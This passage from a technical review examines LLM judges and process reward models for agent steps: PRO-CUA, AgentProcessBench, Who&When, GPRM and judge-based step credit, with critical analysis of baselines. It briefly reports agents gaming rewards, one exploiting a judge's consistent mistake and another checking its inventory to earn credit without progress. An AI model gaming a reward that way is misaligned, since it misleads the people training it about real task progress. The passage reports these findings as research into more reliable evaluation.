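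Some scores are far below the result for a single run, even though the judge chose among five candidates. The single run always used the agent's most likely actions, while the five candidates had to differ from one another and were probably worse on average. A random choice among the five would be a better baseline for measuring the judge's skill.

The prompted judge may also have had trouble processing all of its input. In a separate test with more candidates, Xia and colleagues found that the combined runs exceeded the model's length limit, so some of the text was cut off. Having the judge score one run at a time would avoid this.

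The explicit judge was trained only on runs from a Llama-3-8B agent, but it also worked with other agents. It raised a Llama-3-70B agent's overall score from 62.4 to 74.9, with an average gain of 19 points on the training tasks and eight on the new ones. It improved the overall scores of four other agents, but it lowered a Qwen2.5-14B agent's score on tool queries from 80.0 to 48.3.

WebShop is the only web task of the nine, and the judge was trained on it, so the results don't show transfer to new websites. They are good evidence of transfer between simulated environments.

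### Using a general model to reward computer use

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains computer-use agents with rewards from a general model, either Qwen3-VL-4B or GPT-5-mini. They call this model a PRM, but it is a judge with a grading prompt. It receives the goal, the agent's earlier actions, and a screenshot marked where the agent wants to click, then writes out its reasoning and scores the action 1 or 0. The agent doesn't carry out the action during this stage, so the judge has to predict whether it would help.

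He et al. compared this with a rule that rewards an action only if it matches the one taken in a successful run. The table shows success rates on live websites.

| Agent and reward | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no training | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| 4B, matching rule | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| 4B, prompted judge | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| 8B, no training | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
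| 8B, matching rule | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| 8B, prompted judge | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

The judge's rewards did better than the rule in five of six comparisons. The gains were largest on WebVoyager, whose sites are closest to the training tasks. The judge's lead is less certain on the other two benchmarks, which test the agent beyond those tasks. On Mind2Web-Live, for example, the percentages are consistent with a set of 72 tasks, so the leads would be five and four tasks.

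Better judgment explains only part of the improvement. When the 4B agent trained on the same situations from successful runs, it scored 34.7% on WebVoyager with the rule, 36.6% with the Qwen judge and 36.8% with GPT-5-mini. The full method reached 42.4%. This is probably in large part because a judge can also reward good actions in failed runs, for which the rule has no reference.

The Qwen judge approved over 70% of actions and GPT-5-mini about half, yet the agents trained with them did almost equally well. The training compares several actions proposed in the same situation, so a judge can be too lenient overall as long as it distinguishes better actions from worse ones.

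He et al. argue that training tolerates a judge's mistakes better than search does, because a single wrong choice in search sends the agent down the wrong path. That should be true of random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many examples. But an agent can learn to exploit a consistent mistake, as happened with *ReCode*'s judge of code reasoning.

He and colleagues showed that a prompted judge can provide useful rewards for web actions. Their small judge was the same size as the 4B agent it trained. They didn't compare it with a specialist judge of any size, so we don't know whether Web-Shepherd or WebArbiter would have been better. They tested only on websites, not on desktop programs or mobile apps.

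### The missing test of math-trained judges

Step judges for agents are still fairly new. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) observes that most process reward models are for tasks without an environment, such as mathematics. *CUARewardBench* (2025) said that how well reward models for computer use work in general was largely unverified.

Xia and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, using their explicit judge, trained only on agent tasks, to choose among five solutions to mathematical problems. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.1% on GSM8K and rose from 48.4% to 49.2% on a set of 500 MATH problems. They conclude that the judge acquired general reasoning abilities, but the result looks more like an absence of transfer, because a judge with useful mathematical skill should raise accuracy when choosing among five solutions.

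Math-trained judges' results on tool calls varied too much between tool sets to predict their performance on web pages. The planning puzzles that Pisano and Navigli used can't stand in for web pages either, because each puzzle states its rules in full.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run on WebPRMBench, which presents its pages as text. Researchers could train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on PRM800K and another on web actions, then compare both with the original model, prompted to act as a judge. If long pages have to be shortened for the math-trained judge, all three should get the same shortened text. Reporting results by type of wrong action would also help, because a math-trained judge might reject an action that refers to a button that isn't on the page, which resembles a false statement, but still approve clicking the link for the wrong *Dune*.

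## Prompted general models as judges of agent steps

On tool calls, the best prompted models picked the better of two actions about three times out of four. Reviewing an agent's whole run is harder, because the judge has to label every step without being told that one of the options is wrong. AgentProcessBench tests 20 prompted models on this task against human labels.

### How people labeled the runs

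Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of four existing tests and had five models attempt every task. This gave 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps. Two people labeled each run independently, agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion.

A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. The office agent that had to send Priya Shah her contract would probably get these labels:

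| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches the shared drive and finds nothing | 0 | sensible, but no progress |
| 2. Enters the wrong client number | −1 | factual error |
| 3. Emails another client's contract to Shah | −1 | breaks the policy and builds on step 2 |
| 4. Notices the mistake and fetches the right file | +1 | corrects an earlier error |
| 5. Sends the right contract | +1 | completes the task |

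After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. In the greatest-common-factor solution, line 4 would get −1 because it uses the wrong factorization. Line 3 doesn't depend on that error, so it could still get +1.

The annotators could consult official solutions and labels from three models to make the hardest runs easier to label. They don't seem to have copied those labels, since each model agreed with the final labels on only 67% to 72% of steps. Two of the models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the judges, and the annotators' access to their labels might have raised their scores slightly.

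Each judge received the complete run and descriptions of the tools, but no solution. The prompt instructed it to analyze the steps one by one before giving its labels, and to judge each step only on the information the agent had at the time. A model that has read the whole run may not be able to follow the second instruction.

### The score for approving everything

The table compares nine of the 20 judges with a no-skill baseline that labels every step +1. The baseline is estimated, as before, from the published label shares and run lengths. The "all steps" column counts every step equally, so the long service conversations in τ²-Bench affect it most.

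| Judge | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | All steps | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 75.8 | 79.7 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 70.6 | 66.6 | 79.8 | 78.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 71.4 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 80.4 | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 72.3 | 70.9 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 70.0 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
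| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 59.7 | 45.9 | 70.9 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| *Always +1* | *53* | *38* | *77* | *66* | *63* | *unknown* |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.4 | 39.9 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.3 | 36.6 | 64.6 | 56.9 | 54.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.3 | 22.5 | 37.7 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 37.5 |

Eight of the 20 judges score below the 63% baseline overall: the three Llama models, four versions of Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-8B without thinking. Qwen3-8B with thinking scores too close to the baseline to tell whether it is better or worse. If the four parts are weighted equally, the baseline falls to about 58%, and six judges still score below it.

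On BFCL, only Kimi-K2.5 with thinking and the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash beat the baseline, and Gemini without thinking beats it by less than a point. GPT-5.2 with thinking scores about 12 points below it. On GAIA, where most steps are wrong, always answering −1 would score 52%. Ten of the 11 smaller open models, which have 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, score lower than that.

A judge can be useful even if its accuracy only matches the baseline of approving every step. Suppose 77 of an agent's 100 steps are good and 23 are bad. A judge that catches 15 of the bad steps and wrongly rejects 15 good ones has 77% accuracy, the same as a judge that approves everything, but someone reviewing the run would much prefer the first judge. Step accuracy therefore shows that the smaller judges make many mistakes, but not that they have no skill.

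First-error accuracy has a similar problem, since a judge that approves every step is scored as correct on every run without an error. The published statistics imply that at least 20% of the runs have no error, and the share could be much higher because 47% of the runs succeeded. Qwen3-8B's score of 40.7% may therefore be little better than a judge would get by approving every step. Llama-3.2-3B scores nearly as high, at 37.5%, although it labels only about a third of the steps correctly.

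Gemini 3 Flash has the best score, 65.8%, but still gets the first error wrong in about one run in three. The newest models in the comparison, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5, are no longer current. Newer models would probably do better, though the AgentProcessBench results can't show by how much.

### Approval, neutral steps and thinking

Fan and colleagues examined the errors of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B and found that both give +1 too often. The bias is stronger in Qwen3-30B and is the main reason for its lower accuracy. If a judge has to stop bad actions before an agent takes them, giving +1 too often is more dangerous than giving it too rarely.

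Both models did worst on neutral steps, which they often labeled +1. This is understandable, because a search's usefulness may depend on what the agent later does with the results. However, only about 5% of the steps are neutral, so mislabeling all of them would lower step accuracy by about five points. Wrong steps make up about a third of the total, so approving them lowers accuracy much more.

Some judges also rejected good steps because they had read too much into the rules or invented new ones. Small factual errors and policy violations were easy for judges to miss in long messages.

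Every model judged longer runs less accurately. On the longest quarter of runs in each part, step accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower and first-error accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower. These runs may also contain harder tasks, so length might not explain the whole drop.

The judges usually did better with thinking modes, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. They wrote an analysis of each step even without these modes, so the comparison measures the value of extra reasoning.

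| Model | Step accuracy, without → with thinking | First-error accuracy, without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3 → 81.6 | 55.0 → 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4 → 75.9 | 56.8 → 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4 → 72.8 | 55.2 → 59.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1 → 71.0 | 58.3 → 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.0 → 68.5 | 43.9 → 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 → 63.2 | 40.7 → 46.0 |

GPT-5.2 is the exception, as its step accuracy on BFCL fell from 71.6% to 64.9% with thinking. GPT-5.2-Chat also did better than the thinking version on BFCL, and Fan and colleagues suggest that chat models suit long exchanges while thinking models suit single hard questions. Alternatively, thinking may have made GPT-5.2 stricter, which would lower its accuracy on BFCL, where most steps are correct, and raise it on GAIA, where it rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. But thinking also improved its accuracy on τ²-Bench, where about two-thirds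 of the steps are correct, so strictness can't be the whole explanation.

Model size matters less than one might expect. Llama-3.3-70B scores below Qwen3-4B on step accuracy, and an older 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than Qwen3-8B at choosing between tool calls. Prompted general models vary so much in ability that a comparison with a specialist depends heavily on which model the researchers prompt.

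None of the judges in AgentProcessBench was trained on mathematics, so its results can't show whether prompted judges are better than math-trained ones at judging agent steps. A classifier judge trained on PRM800K would probably struggle with steps that build on or repair a mistake, because PRM800K contains few of them.

### Choosing among eight runs

Step labels can also help choose a run. Fan and colleagues had several models judge eight runs on each of a set of GAIA questions and compared ways of using the verdicts to choose one. One method took the first run the judge considered successful. Another took the run with the highest share of steps labelled good. A third kept the runs the judge considered successful and chose among them by their step labels. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

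| Judge | Verdict on the whole run | Share of good steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 |

A majority vote scored 49.1%, and a perfect judge would have scored 77.4%. The two Qwen judges did worse than the majority vote when they relied on their overall verdicts. Adding step labels to the overall verdict helped every judge, so the labels contain some information that the verdict doesn't. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 53 questions. On a set that size, DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking got about eight more questions right than the majority vote and about three more than Gemini 3 Flash.

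For all five judges, counting the good steps in a run did worse than using the share of steps that were good. A count favors long runs, and an agent can add correct steps without getting any closer to an answer.

### Finding the step that decided a failure

A developer whose agent has failed often wants to know which mistake to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether prompted models can find it in systems where several agents take turns. They define a *decisive error* by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. Step t is a decisive error if

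Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If there are several, the judge has to find the earliest.

This can give a different answer from the first −1 label. If the office agent's task is only to get Shah her contract, the run succeeds and contains no decisive error, even though the agent disclosed another client's document. If any disclosure counts as failure, the decisive error is the wrong client number in step 2, because entering the correct number would have prevented the disclosure.

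The dataset, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 systems working on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. A software tool generated all but one of the systems. Three experts labeled the runs by reading the logs and, when necessary, visiting the websites the agents had used. They spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first answers.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues prompted a model in three ways: to read the whole log at once, to read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or to repeatedly narrow the log to the half it judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the one hand-designed system, the best step accuracy was 8.8%. Some methods did worse than guessing, and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 weren't accurate enough to be practical either.

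These figures are much lower than the 65.8% in AgentProcessBench, but the tasks are different. Every run in Who&When failed, so a judge never gets credit for answering that there was no error. It also has to work out which of several mistakes mattered, which the experts found difficult. The models are also older. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a judge that labels most steps correctly can also explain why a run failed.

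### A math-trained judge on agent runs

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, tested a judge on agent runs after training it only on mathematics. They built it from Qwen3 models with four and 14 billion parameters. It is a reasoning judge, but it receives more than most. For each step, it sees the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and all the later steps. It then writes four checks before its verdict:

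- whether the step agrees with what came before
- whether later steps make sensible use of it
- whether it still serves the original problem
- whether it is valid in itself

A larger model inserted errors into 80,000 mathematical solutions and analysed them, and the judge first learned to imitate those analyses. The judge was then trained by reinforcement learning on about 20,000 hard cases from PRM800K, with a reward for each correct verdict. Because many PRM800K solutions end at the first mistake, the researchers had a model write continuations that led to wrong answers.

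The agent test was Agent Error Bench, where the task is to find the earliest critical error in a run. The table shows how often each method found it. AgentDebug is a debugging method for agents that uses GPT-4.1.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted directly | 28 | 30 | 26 |
| AgentDebug, using GPT-4.1 | 35 | 42 | 58 |
| GPRM, 4B | 38 | 44 | 60 |
| GPRM, 14B | 46 | 51 | 67 |

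Math-trained judges have rarely been tested on web actions, but this evaluation includes WebShop. It is also the most encouraging result for transfer from mathematics to agents, because a four-billion-parameter judge trained without step labels from agent runs did much better than a directly prompted GPT-4.1.

It isn't clear how much of that lead came from the mathematical training. AgentDebug raised GPT-4.1's average from 28% to 45% without any training, only about two points below the 4B judge. A more careful way of examining the run could therefore explain most of the 4B judge's lead over plain GPT-4.1. Not every procedure helps, though, since repeatedly halving the log lowered GPT-4.1's average to 19%. The results don't include an untrained Qwen3 model that receives the same information and writes the same four checks, so they show that a math-trained judge can find errors in agent runs,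 but not that it learned to do so from the mathematical training.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues also report good results on naming the part of the agent that caused the error. They don't explain how a judge that learned to end with "correct" or "incorrect" does this without further adaptation.

In their tests on mathematics, the 4B judge had an average F1 of 72.3 on ProcessBench before reinforcement learning. Removing the later steps lowered that to 56.3, and removing its own earlier verdicts instead lowered it to 61.1. The 16-point drop may overstate how much hindsight helps, because the judge had been trained with the later steps. In the same comparison, GenPRM's 7B judge scored 74.3 without the later steps, the same as the 4B judge after reinforcement learning.

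A judge can easily read later steps when the run is over, but not when it has to approve an action in advance. A search through mathematical solutions has to complete each candidate before the judge can assess it this way, which increased the amount of text processed by 72%. An agent would have to carry out the proposed action to show the judge what follows, which is too late if the action is sending an email. The Agent Error Bench results are therefore evidence about reviewing finished runs. The researchers did not use the judge to guide a live agent and left that for future work.

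### Step rewards from an untrained judge

A prompted judge may be useful in training even if it isn't accurate enough to review runs on its own. In their study of decision models, Fan, Zheng and colleagues tested this with Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with only a probability. They asked it whether each step had made progress, without training it for the task.

Suppose p is the judge's probability for a step, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its probabilities over all eight attempts at the same task. The step's credit is

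c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

Training adds this credit, multiplied by a weight, to the signal from the final result. If μ and σ are both 0.20, a step with a probability of 0.60 gets a credit of +2, and one with 0.05 gets −0.75. The 0.1 in the formula prevents large credits when the judge scores every step about the same.

Judging steps is most useful when all eight attempts at a task fail. Their final results are then identical, so comparing them gives almost no training signal. The judge can still give more credit to an attempt that opened the fridge and took the potato than to one that walked in circles. At the start of training, all eight attempts failed on nine of 16 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on 14 of 16 in WebShop.

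The plain formula discouraged buying in WebShop, but in ALFWorld it raised the success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms like those used in training and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms, averaged over three training runs. It also improved two stronger training methods that already had their own step-level signals, but by only about five to seven points.

Replacing the judge with a simple rule worked worse than giving no step credit. The rule scored a step 1 if the action was valid, had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step, and 0 otherwise. After 60 rounds of training, agents succeeded 72.1% of the time with the judge's scores, 37.1% with no step credit and 11.4% with the rule. Under the rule, the agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which counts as having an effect but doesn't advance the task. The experiment used only one training run for each version, but the differences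 are large.

The judge seems to recognize useful actions. In runs that mixed expert and random moves, it gave an average probability of 0.92 to picking up an object the task named and 0.07 to picking up another object. It gave 0.44 to visiting a place for the first time and 0.17 to returning to one.

The judge had a good deal of help, however. The ALFWorld question lists what counts as progress, including searching new places and using the right appliance. For WebShop, the researchers chose among four wordings by testing them on episodes with known labels. The judge was also given each run's final result. That result doesn't seem to have dominated its scores in ALFWorld, where it explained 7% of their variation and the kind of step explained 39%. The judge is "untrained" only in the sense that the researchers didn't train it, since its maker's training data is unknown.

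Fan, Zheng and colleagues also ran the decision model and a prompted Claude Sonnet 5 on samples from four error-finding tests, including ProcessBench and Who&When. The decision model cost $0.06 to $0.73 per thousand items and took about a third of a second per item, while Claude cost $10.70 to $27.20 per thousand and took seven to ten seconds per item. The paper reports no accuracy for either model on these samples, so the comparison doesn't show whether the cheaper model is less accurate, or by how much.
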